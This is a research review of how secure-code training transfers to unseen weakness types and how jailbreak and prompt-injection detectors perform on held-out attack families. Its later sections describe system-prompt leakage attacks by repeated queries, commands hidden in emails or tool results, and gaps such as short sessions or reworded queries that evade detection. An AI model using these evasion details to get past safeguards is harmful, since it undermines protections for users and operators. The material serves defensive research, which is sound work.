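To test transfer, Wang and colleagues sorted weaknesses into two groups by hand. The injection group has 27 types, including SQL injection and path traversal, and the memory-safety group has 15, including out-of-bounds writes. They trained QwQ-32B on tasks from one group, excluding any that also had a weakness from the second group, and then tested it on the second group. This design leaves a whole cluster of related classes out of training, so it is considerably stricter than SafeCoder's test.

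Both directions produced gains, but the published table contains an error. For the model trained on injection and tested on memory-safety tasks, it lists 73.3% of all programs as both secure and correct, and 51.3% of correct programs as secure. The first figure can't be higher than the second, because both count the programs that are secure and correct, but the first divides by all programs and the second by only the correct ones. The figures for the opposite direction, 89.3% and 68.8%, have the same problem.

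The most likely explanation is that the table swaps the two scores but lists the gains in the correct rows. The corrected figures would then be as follows.

| Training | Test | Secure-and-correct rate | Secure share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | 42.4% → 51.3% (+8.9) | 47.3% → 73.3% (+26.0) |
| Memory safety | Injection | 44.0% → 68.8% (+24.8) | 50.0% → 89.3% (+39.3) |

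These starting rates are close to those for the whole benchmark, 48.2% and 57.5%. If the gains were also in the wrong rows, the secure-and-correct rate on memory-safety tasks would have started at only 25.3%, and training on injection would have raised the share of working programs from about 39% to 70%. But on the whole benchmark, SecPI's training lowered that share from about 84% to 71%.

A smaller discrepancy is that the paper's abstract, repeated on the research group's web page, gives the gain on memory-safety tasks as 9.9 points instead of 8.9. Both figures are well above SafeCoder's 1.6, and the secure share of correct programs, which is closer to what SafeCoder's test measured, rose by much more.

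The groups are not fully separate. The injection group includes "improper input validation" and "use of potentially dangerous function", and either label can apply to code that causes a memory error. The researchers also separated tasks by their labels, not by what the teacher wrote about them. A teacher told to list possible weaknesses could have mentioned memory errors during an injection task, even if only to dismiss them.

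The memory-safety training may also have involved few memory errors in the usual sense. The training tasks were in Python, which normally prevents such errors. But Wang and colleagues put excessive memory allocation and infinite loops in the same group, and these can easily occur in Python. If such tasks dominated, the model learned to resist injection attacks mainly from tasks about wasted resources. That would be transfer between very different weaknesses, and it would suggest that the model learned a habit of checking for weaknesses more than any particular defence.

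CWEval also has only about 120 tasks, so each group must be small. If 30 tasks concerned memory safety, a gain of 8.9 points would amount to fewer than three tasks. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate result for memory-safety tasks after training that included them, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio. The 24.8-point gain on injection is larger than the 14-point gain across the whole benchmark after full training, presumably because injection tasks are easier to improve on.

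### Why finding the weakness matters

An experiment with different prompts suggests what the model learns from the teacher's reasoning. Wang and colleagues made a second set of training data using a prompt that told the teacher which weakness types were relevant to each task. This prompt worked better than any other when given directly to the original model. But training on the reasoning produced with it gave much worse results than training on the reasoning from the ordinary SecPI prompt.

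The difference comes from what the teacher's reasoning contains. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns a file by name. A teacher that has to find the weakness itself might reason that the name comes from a user, that a user could type `../` to reach files outside the permitted folder, and that the program must therefore check the file's final location. A teacher told to prevent path traversal can go straight to the check. A model trained on the shorter reasoning learns how to apply the defence but not how to tell when a task needs it. It needs both skills in ordinary use, where nobody names the weakness for it.

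If the search for weaknesses is what carries over, the subject of the training tasks should matter less than the reasoning. Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments supports this. They replaced the security-relevant tasks with practical programming tasks that a classifier had judged irrelevant to security, but still had the teacher look for weaknesses. QwQ-32B's secure-and-correct rate rose by 7.6 points, more than half the usual gain. When they used puzzles from programming competitions instead, the rate fell by 2.3 points. They suggest that the teacher had nothing real to analyse in those puzzles and often invented weaknesses.

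Two more results suggest that SecPI mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. QwQ-32B gained 8.6 points from training on its own reasoning, produced under the special prompt, so the training data can't have contained facts the model hadn't already learned. Most of the improvement also came from the first 437 examples, which are too few to teach 100 kinds of weakness from scratch.

A model trained to reason about security can still perform poorly. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model to refer to explicit security rules and then uses reinforcement learning. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, this model had a secure-and-correct rate of 30.9% on CWEval, below all four SecPI models. It was also by far the weakest at ordinary programming, so the comparison provides little evidence about which training method is better.

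### Giving the model written guidelines

In *RESCUE*, Shi and Zhang (2025) used 704 examples from SafeCoder's training data without training the model on them. They had a language model summarise the repairs for each weakness type as short guidelines. One guideline is to replace `yaml.load()`, a Python function that can run commands hidden in a data file, with the safer `yaml.safe_load()`. They also cut each example to the lines relevant to security, which shortened the programs from about 90 lines to 17.

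For each new task, RESCUE has the model write a draft and describe what could go wrong. RESCUE then uses the draft, the functions the draft calls and the description to search for relevant guidelines and a safe example. The model writes the final program with the guidelines and the example in its prompt.

Shi and Zhang tested five models on 94 tasks, 52 with weakness types covered by the guidelines and 42 with other types. The secure-and-correct rate rose by an average of 8.7 points on the covered types and 3.9 points on the others, a ratio of 0.45. This isn't transfer in the strict sense, because the model itself doesn't change, but it does show that the examples SafeCoder used contain lessons that apply more widely. Models trained on those examples at the token level seem not to have learned these lessons.

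The 3.9-point gain on uncovered types is small, however. It amounts to fewer than two of the 42 tasks per model, and individual gains ranged from 0.9 to 6.7 points. One of the five models did slightly worse on the covered types and gained the most on the uncovered ones, which is hard to explain except by chance. The guidelines may also have worked partly as a general reminder about security. Giving the models guidelines for randomly chosen weaknesses would show how much of the gain came from the guidelines' content.

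Shi and Zhang give three reasons why the guidelines might help with other weaknesses. Different types of weakness often share a pattern, as the various kinds of buffer overflow do. Many secure coding rules apply broadly. A guideline may also prompt the model to use related knowledge from pretraining. For the same reasons, summaries should work better than raw examples, and they did. When the researchers searched the original code instead of the guidelines and shortened examples, the secure-and-correct rate fell by about 10 points or more for all three models they tested, and two of the models did worse than with no help.

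### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, claim substantial transfer for Tree-like Self-Play, a method that trains no explicit reasoning. It starts from 1,353 repaired C and C++ functions in the DiverseVul dataset. A language model marks the points in each function where a programmer could easily have introduced a flaw. One such point is just before a function copies text. The safe function uses `strncpy`, which limits the length, but a careless programmer might have used `strcpy`, which doesn't.

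The model in training then continues the function from that point in its own way, and training teaches it to prefer the original safe version. The loss for each pair is

loss = log(1 + e^−(f(safe) − f(own))),

where f = λ × log(P_new / P_old). P_new is the probability that the model being trained gives the program, P_old is the probability from the model before this round, and λ sets the strength of the training. At the start of a round the two probabilities are equal, so both f values are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the model doubles the probability of the safe version and halves that of its own, then with λ = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. The improved model writes the alternatives for the next round.

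Unlike SafeCoder's unsafe examples, which come from other people's mistakes, these come from what the model would write, so training targets errors the model is likely to make. However, the published algorithm treats every continuation as the worse one without checking that it contains a flaw. If the model writes a different but equally safe program, training still pushes it away from that program, and this must happen more often as the model improves.

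Chen and colleagues used Tree-like Self-Play to train CodeLlama-7B, a model also used in the SafeCoder study. Although the training languages did not include Python, the model's security pass rate on Python tasks was 75.8%, compared with 57.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. They also report fewer vulnerabilities of types that were absent from training, but they give the reduction as 24.5% in the abstract and 32% in the introduction. If these are proportional reductions, a failure rate of 40% would fall to about 30% or 27%.

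Some of the supposedly unseen types may have been familiar to the model. Many of DiverseVul's 150 weakness types are parents, children or close relatives of one another. Some examples of a removed type would also stay in the training data because of the unreliable labels described earlier. Grouping related types, as Wang and colleagues did, and checking the labels by hand would make the test more convincing.

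### Explaining the different results

SecPI transferred much better than SafeCoder, but the amount of training data is unlikely to explain why, since SecPI had 1,327 examples and SafeCoder had 1,268. The number of weakness types is a more plausible explanation, since SecPI covered 100 and SafeCoder covered 25. But SecPI's gains were still large in the test of transfer between injection and memory safety, where it trained on at most 27 types in one direction and 15 in the other. Covering more types may help, but transfer evidently doesn't require 100.

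The base models differed more. SafeCoder's base models had at most seven billion parameters and couldn't reason at length, while SecPI's, QwQ-32B, has 32 billion and was already a reasoning model. He and colleagues found that asking their models to write secure code made little difference, whereas SecPI's prompt alone raised QwQ-32B's rate by 12.5 points. If the older models had less usable knowledge of security, no method could have brought out much of it.

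SafeCoder's method did not work well on newer models, though. When Shi and Zhang applied it to three models from 2024, the share of secure programs rose by 7.3 points on average, but the share of working programs fell by 7.9, and the secure-and-correct rate rose by only 1.5. These models had already been through instruction training, and He and colleagues say their work doesn't address applying SafeCoder to such models. Shi and Zhang also didn't separate the SafeCoder results by trained and untrained weakness types. The experiment is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a better base model isn't enough.

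SafeCoder and SecPI were also tested on different benchmarks, so their results on weakness types they weren't trained on can't be compared directly. SafeCoder's original tests relied on a code scanner, which can pass a program that doesn't work. On CWEval, which SecPI used, Li, Rabbi and colleagues found that SafeCoder's training lowered the share of programs that were both secure and correct, from 8.9% to 7.1% for CodeLlama-7B and from 12.5% to 11.5% for Mistral-7B. The share fell mainly because the models wrote fewer working programs.

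The remaining candidate is reasoning. The best evidence for it comes from SecPI's experiments with different prompts and tasks, which changed the content of the reasoning but kept the base model and benchmark the same. SecPI ran these experiments on the whole benchmark, not on held-out types, so they show that searching for weaknesses makes the training more effective, but only suggest that it makes the training transfer. VulnLLM-R did test on types held out of training and found a similar advantage for reasoning, but in detecting vulnerabilities rather than writing code. If its results hold up on a cleaner split, Tree-like Self-Play would show that training can transfer in a small model without explicit reasoning.

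A single experiment could separate these explanations. It would use the same tasks, the same safe programs and the same two groups of weaknesses throughout, and train copies of one base model in four ways:

- with SafeCoder's two losses on pairs of safe and unsafe programs
- on the safe programs alone
- on the safe programs with reasoning that searches for the weakness
- on the safe programs with reasoning that starts from the correct weakness type

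The researchers would give every copy the same test on the held-out group, and would run the programs as part of it. They would repeat the experiment with a weaker base model. For each base model, they would also train a copy on both groups, to show how much direct training on the held-out group achieves.

Comparing safe programs alone with safe programs plus a search would measure the effect of reasoning, since nothing else would differ. If SafeCoder's losses transferred well on the stronger base model and poorly on the weaker one, the base model would be the main cause. If all four methods transferred about equally on the same model, the earlier contrast would have come mostly from the benchmarks and the data. Adding hard-coded passwords to the test would be useful, because they belong to neither group and involve no outside input.

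## Improving results on rare classes that are already known

When a type of weakness has a name and at least a few examples, developers can target it directly instead of relying on transfer. They can weight those examples more heavily in training, build a separate detector for the type, or have a language model write more examples. Rare types are worth this effort because many are severe. *LIVABLE* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) sorted the National Vulnerability Database's records from 2012 to 2022 into 325 types and classed 253 as rare. These had an average severity of 7.01 out of 10, which counts as high.

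### Repeating and reweighting examples

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a type with few examples has little influence. A class-weighted loss multiplies each example's loss by a weight for its class:

L = −(1/N) Σ w_c log p,

where N is the number of examples, p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and w_c is the weight of the example's class c. A simple choice is w_c = n_max / n_c, where n_c is the number of examples of class c and n_max is the number in the largest class.

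Suppose a model learns to name the type of a flaw from 3,000 examples of SQL injection and 20 of hard-coded passwords. At some point in training, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each SQL injection example and 0.1 for each password example. The loss is then 0.105 per SQL injection example and 2.303 per password example, or 316 and 46 in total. The model gets every password example wrong, yet they make up only 13% of the total loss that training tries to reduce. Giving each password example 150 times the weight of an SQL injection example raises that share to 96%.

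Oversampling, which repeats the examples of rare classes, has much the same effect. Showing the model each password 150 times adds as much to the total loss as giving it a weight of 150. But neither method adds information, so the model still has only twenty passwords to learn from, and it may memorise them.

He et al. used a mild form of oversampling for SafeCoder. They treated each combination of weakness type and programming language as a class, and randomly repeated examples in any class with fewer than 20 until it had 20. They chose that number by training StarCoder-1B with several different minimums, five times each. A higher minimum raised the average share of secure programs and made results vary less between runs, but going beyond 20 helped little. The variation probably fell because results for a class with one or two examples depended less on when training reached them. For general-purpose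 models, a minimum of 40 worked better.

The benefit was for types in the training data. The SafeCoder models that hardly improved on untrained types had the same oversampling.

### What common types can lose

Giving rare types extra weight in training can make a model worse at common ones. Wen and colleagues compared several losses for classifying vulnerable functions from BigVul by vulnerability type. They called a type common if it had more than 200 examples and rare if it had fewer than 50. Their published percentages imply a test set of 622 common, 68 intermediate and 13 rare functions, so the table gives the results as numbers of correct answers.

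| Network and loss | Common (of 622) | Intermediate (of 68) | Rare (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, ordinary loss | 238 | 5 | 3 |
| Devign, class-weighted loss | 174 | 25 | 5 |
| LIVABLE's network, ordinary loss | 377 | 35 | 5 |
| LIVABLE's network, class-weighted loss | 376 | 37 | 7 |
| LIVABLE's network, shifting loss | 403 | 40 | 7 |

Using the weights with Devign, an older network, led to 22 more correct answers on intermediate and rare types but 64 fewer on common ones. With LIVABLE's stronger network, the weights caused almost no drop in correct answers on common types.

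The shifting loss in the last row is LIVABLE's own contribution. Early in training it consists mostly of focal loss,

−(1 − p)^γ log p,

which reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right. In the password example, with γ = 1, the loss for each SQL injection falls from 0.105 to 0.011, but the loss for each password only falls from 2.303 to 2.072. The passwords' share of the total rises from 13% to 57%, although the formula makes no use of how many there are.

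LIVABLE starts with rare types, using focal loss, because Wen and colleagues assume that common types are easier to learn. It then moves towards label smoothing, which discourages overconfident answers and which they found more helpful for common types. The weight of the focal loss is 1 − (t/t_max)², where t is the number of passes through the data so far and t_max is the planned total. This weight is still 0.75 halfway through training and reaches 0 at the end.

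The schedule produced 33 more correct answers than the ordinary loss, but 26 were on common types and only 2 on rare ones. A simple class-weighted loss did equally well on the rare types. There were only 13 test functions of rare types, so the improvement from 5 to 7 correct answers could easily be chance.

### A separate expert for each group of types

*One-for-All Does Not Work! Enhancing Vulnerability Detection by Mixture-of-Experts (MoE)* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MoEVD, a system that divides vulnerability detection among 12 detectors, called experts. Each expert specialises in one high-level branch of the CWE tree, except that branches with fewer than 100 examples share an expert, so the rarest types don't get their own.

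An expert learns to flag functions with flaws from its own branch and reject all others, including functions with other flaws. When Yang and colleagues left functions with other flaws out of the negative examples, MoEVD's overall F1 fell from 0.44 to 0.41.

Another model, the router, decides which experts examine a piece of code. It learns from vulnerable functions only, and its task is to name the branch that each flaw belongs to. Its loss combines the focal formula with weights for rare classes. When new code arrives, MoEVD consults the two experts that the router considers most suitable. Suppose the router gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. A softmax function, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, converts these to 0.57 and 0.43. If the first expert puts the chance of a flaw at 0.8 and the second puts it at 0.2, the combined estimate is

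0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.2 = 0.54.

On rare types, Yang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.29 for MoEVD and 0.27 for a single detector built on the same base model, a gain of 7.3%. MoEVD caught 42% of the rare flaws, compared with 32% for the single detector, with almost the same precision. The F1 gain on common types was slightly larger, from 0.34 to 0.37.

"Rare" is defined broadly here and covers every type except the four most common labels. Those 84 types account for 44% of BigVul's vulnerabilities and include out-of-bounds reads, which have about 600 examples in the dataset. The result is therefore weak evidence about types with twenty examples.

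MoEVD's weak point is its router. For 36% of vulnerable functions, neither of the two experts it chose was the right one. MoEVD caught 28% of the flaws in those functions, compared with 56% in the rest. Yang and colleagues estimate that perfect routing would raise the overall F1 from 0.44 to 0.51.

A new type makes routing even harder, because the router can only choose among experts for the types it was trained on. It will send the code to the experts whose usual flaws look most similar, and those experts have learned to reject every flaw but their own. Al Atiiq and colleagues' single-type classifiers often flagged related flaws, but they had only learned to tell one type from safe code. MoEVD's training discourages that overlap, so its specialisation may improve results on known types but worsen them on new ones. Yang and colleagues propose training another expert and retraining the router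 whenever a new type appears, which requires labelled examples of that type.

### Writing the missing examples

If real examples are scarce, a language model can write more. Li and colleagues divide this task among four roles filled by language models. The "context and threat modeler" receives a CWE number and description, then invents an application and a way to attack it, keeping track of earlier inventions to avoid repeating them. The "vulnerable implementer" writes a function with the flaw and doesn't mention it in the comments. The "security auditor" finds the flaw and writes a repaired version, and the "security reviewer" checks that only the first version has the flaw. For hard-coded credentials, the result might be a clinic's booking program that connects to its database with a password in the source code, along with a version that reads the password from a protected setting.

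Li and colleagues added 100 vulnerable functions for each of 25 weakness types to TitanVul, their training set of 38,863 vulnerable functions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the added examples, and GPT-4o checked each pair independently. UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul, their independent test, then rose from 0.767 to 0.874 overall and from 0.60 to 0.83 on hard-coded credentials.

Some of that improvement may come from a style shared by the training and test functions, because the same four-role process generated BenchVul's synthetic functions. Only 21 real examples of hard-coded credentials were available, so at least 29 of the test's 50 vulnerable functions of that type must be synthetic. None of them is in the training set, but functions from the same generator can still resemble each other.

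The generator wrote both the flawed and the repaired versions, so their shared style doesn't by itself reveal which functions are vulnerable, but stylistic differences between them could. The auditor adds comments to each repair, describing the original flaw and explaining the change. If those comments stayed in the code, a detector could learn that functions with such comments are safe and score well on the synthetic test functions without learning anything about passwords.

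Shared style is a less convincing explanation for the overall improvement. Accuracy rose by almost 11 points on average across the 25 types, and nearly all of them improved, though types with thousands of real examples should have needed few or no synthetic test functions. To find out how much of the gain on rare types is genuine, researchers could remove all comments and score the real and synthetic test functions separately. They could also generate the training examples with a different model from the one used to generate the synthetic test functions.

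### Training pairs from a list of weaknesses

*PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) generates data for models that write code. It starts with a list that pairs programming languages with weakness types. For each pair, a general language model describes situations in which the weakness tends to arise and turns them into ordinary programming tasks. The tasks must sound natural and not ask for unsafe code. *PROSEC* generates 10,000 tasks per weakness type, at a cost of about $5, and keeps the 2,000 most varied.

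The model being trained then attempts the tasks. If a code scanner finds a flaw in its program, the model receives the scanner's report and tries to repair the program. If the repaired version passes the scanner, it becomes the preferred answer in a training pair, with the flawed version as the rejected answer.

Programs that pass the scanner on the first attempt would be simpler to collect, but they may avoid the risk altogether. If asked for a program that lists the files in a folder, the model might write one that always runs the same command. An attacker can't inject anything into that program, but training on it wouldn't teach the model to safely handle a folder name that a user types.

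Security pairs alone would teach the model to add defences everywhere. Xu and colleagues therefore include pairs for ordinary tasks, in which ordinary code is the preferred answer and the security repair is the rejected one. When they kept only a tenth of these pairs, the share of vulnerable programs fell to about 6%, but the share of general programming problems the model solved also fell, from about 43% before the training to 15%.

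With ProSec's full method, the share of vulnerable programs from CodeLlama-7B fell from 52% to 26%. Training the same model on SafeCoder's examples of real repairs lowered it only to 40%. ProSec's dataset is about seven times larger, but its size explains only part of the difference. In a smaller test with another model, SafeCoder's data left 33.1% of programs vulnerable, a sample of ProSec's data of the same size left 28.9%, and the full ProSec dataset left 25.0%. All the tests in the main comparison involved weakness types that SafeCoder also covers, so they show the effect of better training on known types.

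A scanner judged the programs in both the training and these tests, so the model may have learned to avoid whatever the scanner looks for. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a competing team, supports this suspicion. ProSec's version of CodeLlama-7B wrote secure programs 77% of the time on the benchmark family that Xu and colleagues had used, up from 64% for the original model. On CWEval, which runs the programs, the rate fell from 24% to 16%. ProSec's version also passed fewer of CWEval's functional tests, which may explain some of the drop.

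### A reward model that knows what to look for

Wu and colleagues replace the scanner with a language model. Scanners check for a fixed set of weakness types in a fixed set of languages, and many can only analyse complete programs that compile. They are also too slow to check the thousands of programs that a model writes during reinforcement learning. If a scanner has no rule for a rare weakness, the model being trained gets full reward for code that contains it.

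In Wu and colleagues' system, SecCoderX, the judge is a reward model with eight billion parameters. It receives the code and the weakness type to check for, reasons about the code and gives a verdict. The type narrows the task from finding any flaw to answering a specific question, such as whether the function contains a hard-coded password. Across four detection benchmarks, the judge's average F1 was 0.679 when it was given the type and 0.640 when it was not.

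The reward model is still unreliable. On PrimeVul, 50.3% of its flags were correct, which is no better than chance if half the functions are vulnerable. Its training data covered about 277 weakness types, but many of them must have had very few examples.

SecCoderX also generates its own programming tasks. A language model is given a known vulnerable function, proposes an application that might contain something similar, and writes a task for that application. It proposes ten applications per function for weakness types with fewer than 1,000 examples and five for the other types. The final set has about 24,000 tasks, roughly 1,000 for each of 24 types, so types that were rare in the original examples are about as common as the others.

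For each program, the model earns

reward = f + v + l + v × l × (1 + s).

Here f is 1 if the answer has the right format, and v is 2 if the reward model detects no flaw of the given type and 0 if it detects one. The length score l compares the program's length with that of the program the model wrote before training. It is 1 if the lengths are similar, −0.5 if the new program is 30–50% shorter and −2 for a larger change. The term s measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

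A secure program of similar length with s = 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6, while an insecure one of similar length earns 2. A nearly empty program contains no flaw, but with s = 0.1 it earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4.4 = −3.4.

Wu and colleagues used a close variant of the secure-and-correct rate that gives partial credit to programs that pass some of the functional tests. SecCoderX raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average over two benchmarks from 32.5% to 35.8%, while SafeCoder and ProSec both lowered it to about 20%. Without the reward for security, SecCoderX reached only 33.2%, so most of the gain came from the reward model. These averages don't show how much of the gain came from rare types.

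### Why the class needs a name

The reward model checks each program for one named weakness. Suppose a task is meant to provoke SQL injection, and the model parameterises the query but writes the database password into the source code. The program can still earn the full reward, because the reward model checked only for SQL injection.

Reweighting and oversampling depend even more on existing examples. If a class has no examples, the weight n_max / n_c is undefined and there is nothing to repeat. Focal loss doesn't need class names because it weights examples by difficulty, but it can only reweight examples already in the training set.

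Synthetic data methods such as Secure-Instruct need only a description of the weakness. From that description, a developer can produce thousands of training tasks for a few dollars, even if no dataset contains a real case. The delay before a new weakness enters training therefore depends mainly on how long it takes someone to notice and describe it. Until then, any protection against it has to transfer from training on other weaknesses.

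## Jailbreak defences tested on kinds of attack left out of training

Protection against new attack families has to transfer from known ones, as it does for software weaknesses nobody has described. Tests of this transfer give conflicting results. Two defences from late 2026 stopped about 96% or more of attacks from families absent from their training. Other detectors did far worse on unfamiliar datasets or under a strict limit on false alarms. Differences between the attacks explain only part of this gap. The harmless prompts in each test also matter, because they determine how readily a defence can block prompts without blocking too many harmless ones.

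### Training on undisguised requests

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, trained a defence on harmful requests with no disguise and then tested it on jailbreaks. The defence leaves the language model's weights alone and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. It selects 20% of the heads and multiplies the output of each by

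α = 5^tanh(z),

where z is a number that the defence computes from the head's own signals. Since tanh runs from −1 to 1, the multiplier runs from 0.2 to 5. A head with z = 0 keeps its normal strength, and one with z = 0.5 roughly doubles it. Training chooses the heads and the rule for z together. It needs only 15 harmful requests, paired with the kind of refusal the model already gives, and 15 harmless ones, paired with the model's usual answers.

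The test covered plain harmful requests and eight types of jailbreak, with 235 prompts of each, on five older open models. The defence trained only on plain requests rejected 96.44% of the prompts, and a version also trained on two types of jailbreak rejected 96.58%.

Both averages include the plain requests, and the undefended models already rejected about 71% of the prompts. For the eight jailbreak types alone, the published results imply that training on plain requests raised the rejection rate from 68.8% to 96.1%.

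Obidov and colleagues also trained versions of the models on each of two jailbreak types alone, again with 15 harmful examples. These versions allow the most useful comparison, between training that leaves a type out and training that includes it. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Type of jailbreak | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on this type |
|---|---|---|---|
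| Written by people | 57.2% | 94.4% | 98.9% |
| Optimised automatically | 69.5% | 95.6% | 98.1% |

In both cases, training on plain requests achieved about 90% of the improvement from direct training, which shows very strong transfer to disguised requests on the same subjects.

Models with the defence trained on plain requests still answered 98.5% of harmless requests, compared with 99.1% for the undefended models. Ordinary fine-tuning on a similar set of 30 examples also rejected 96% of the attacks, but the resulting models answered only 25% of harmless requests.

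The models could probably already detect most of the disguised requests, at least weakly. The defence has only around 10,000 learned numbers, too few to store much information about jailbreaks, and its training examples include the model's own refusals. It seems to strengthen an ability the model already had but did not always use, much as SecPI did for secure coding. A model that had never learned to detect a particular disguise might gain much less.

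### Detecting attacks by their repetition

AdvGuard, the detector from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, caught 99.98% of attacks from attack families left out of its training. In all of those families, an attacker tries many similar queries before one works, and AdvGuard relies on this pattern.

A small language model first scores each query separately and blocks those with a risk score above 0.8. AdvGuard then links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. It adds up the similarities within each linked group and uses a statistical outlier test to find groups with unusually high totals. Finally, a neural network classifies those groups as attacks or ordinary use. It receives the pattern of links and their strengths, but not the words of the queries.

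In a test on three sets of conversations, the first step alone caught 69% of attacks, and adding the outlier test raised this to 100%. The outlier test needs no examples of attacks, so it should work on any attack family that involves enough repetition. The final network mainly reduced false alarms, for example from 6.7% to 3.2% on one set of real conversations.

Strong transfer between these four families is therefore plausible, but it is little evidence of how the defence would handle attacks that need only a few queries. The defence starts analysing linked queries only when a group contains 30 of them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* acknowledges that very short sessions and heavily reworded queries may escape detection.

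The test on left-out families also appears to have been easier than the detector's other tests. It used equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases and produced no false alarms. In tests that mixed attacks into nine times as much harmless traffic, recall fell as low as 91.1% and the false positive rate reached 3.4%. In one of these tests, which mixed all four families into real conversations, about 24% of the flags were wrong. A detector is unlikely to do better on unfamiliar families than in ordinary use, so the near-perfect figure probably reflects an easy test as well as real transfer.

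### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin applied a harder test to simpler detectors, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and commands hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads.

The detectors were linear classifiers that used a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score. This is a simple way to test whether the model represents malicious and harmless prompts differently.

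In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher splits the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. Nearly every test prompt then comes from a dataset that also supplied training prompts. Fomin compared this with leaving one whole dataset out of training at a time and testing on it.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole dataset held out | Difference (points) |
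|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

An AUC of 0.996 means a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs. At 0.912, this happens in 8.8% of pairs, or 22 times as often.

Part of the drop may come from how the held-out AUC was calculated. It combines scores from separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 from one may mean the same as 0.6 from another. But this can't explain the whole drop, because the AUC was as low as 0.655 within a single held-out dataset.

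Results for individual datasets were also hard to predict. One held-out dataset contained attacks that hid commands in the results of an agent's tools. The Llama-3.1-8B classifier caught 98.9% of these attacks, while the Qwen-3.5-2B classifier caught none, although both had looked nearly perfect in cross-validation.

### Recognising the source of a prompt

A detector can do well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so knowing the source is enough to classify those prompts correctly. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify a prompt's source, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

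That classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. People can often interpret these features, for instance as "toxic role-play". Accuracy was 89.1% on the raw activations that the main detector used, so the sources are still easy to tell apart.

To find which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin calculates a retention score for each feature j:

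r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j).

w_j is the feature's weight when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. Retention is the lowest ratio across the left-out datasets. If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the datasets, 1.8 without the emails and 0.06 without one collection of jailbreaks, its retention is 0.03, which means the classifier used that feature almost entirely because of the jailbreak collection.

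Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, rising for Llama from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

A feature that correctly identifies a kind of attack can also have low retention if one dataset supplies nearly all the examples of that attack, because leaving out the dataset can remove much of the feature's weight. One collection of about 10,000 attempts to extract a password accounted for six of the 14 shortcuts, and the only other dataset of such attempts had 114 prompts. Some of those six features may therefore be real signs of this kind of attack.

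Deleting all 14 features barely changed the results, because the classifier could get the same information from the features that remained. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the difference between the two tests.

### Seven remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. He tested the last on Gemma-3-27B and the rest on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how performance changed on held-out datasets.

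| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Learn features from which a second network cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best separate the datasets | −1.75 |
| Weight each example by 1/n, where n is the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight each example by 1/√n | −0.5 |
| Give every attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples within each dataset | 0.0 |
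| Delete the features identified as shortcuts | +0.7 |

None of these remedies comes close to making up the loss. The first also gave unstable results, with large gains on some datasets and losses on others.

The failure of the second remedy is the most informative. Removing the 16 directions lowered performance by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of malicious emails but fell by 34.4 on the dataset of attacks through an agent's tools. If the 16 directions had carried only information about the source, removing them should have helped or done nothing, so information about the source evidently overlaps with information about danger. This makes sense for a dataset in which every email contains a hidden command, because the command makes both the dataset recognisable and the emails dangerous.

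### Leaving out a category of attack

A dataset left out of training may still contain kinds of attack that are in the training data. In an appendix, Fomin compares leaving out one dataset with leaving out every dataset in the same category. The table gives the accuracy on the left-out prompts with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
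| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Commands hidden in other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For jailbreaks and hidden commands, leaving out the rest of the category made little difference. However, the classifier may still have trained on jailbreaks when the "jailbreak" category was missing, because two collections outside these categories also contain jailbreaks and apparently stayed in the training data. The result therefore doesn't establish that a new category is only slightly harder than a new dataset.

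The descriptions of those other collections mention no plain harmful requests, so that category was probably closer to absent from training. The classifier caught fewer than half of the requests in it. Fomin attributes the large drop to the close resemblance between the category's two datasets, which had helped the classifier when only one of them was missing.

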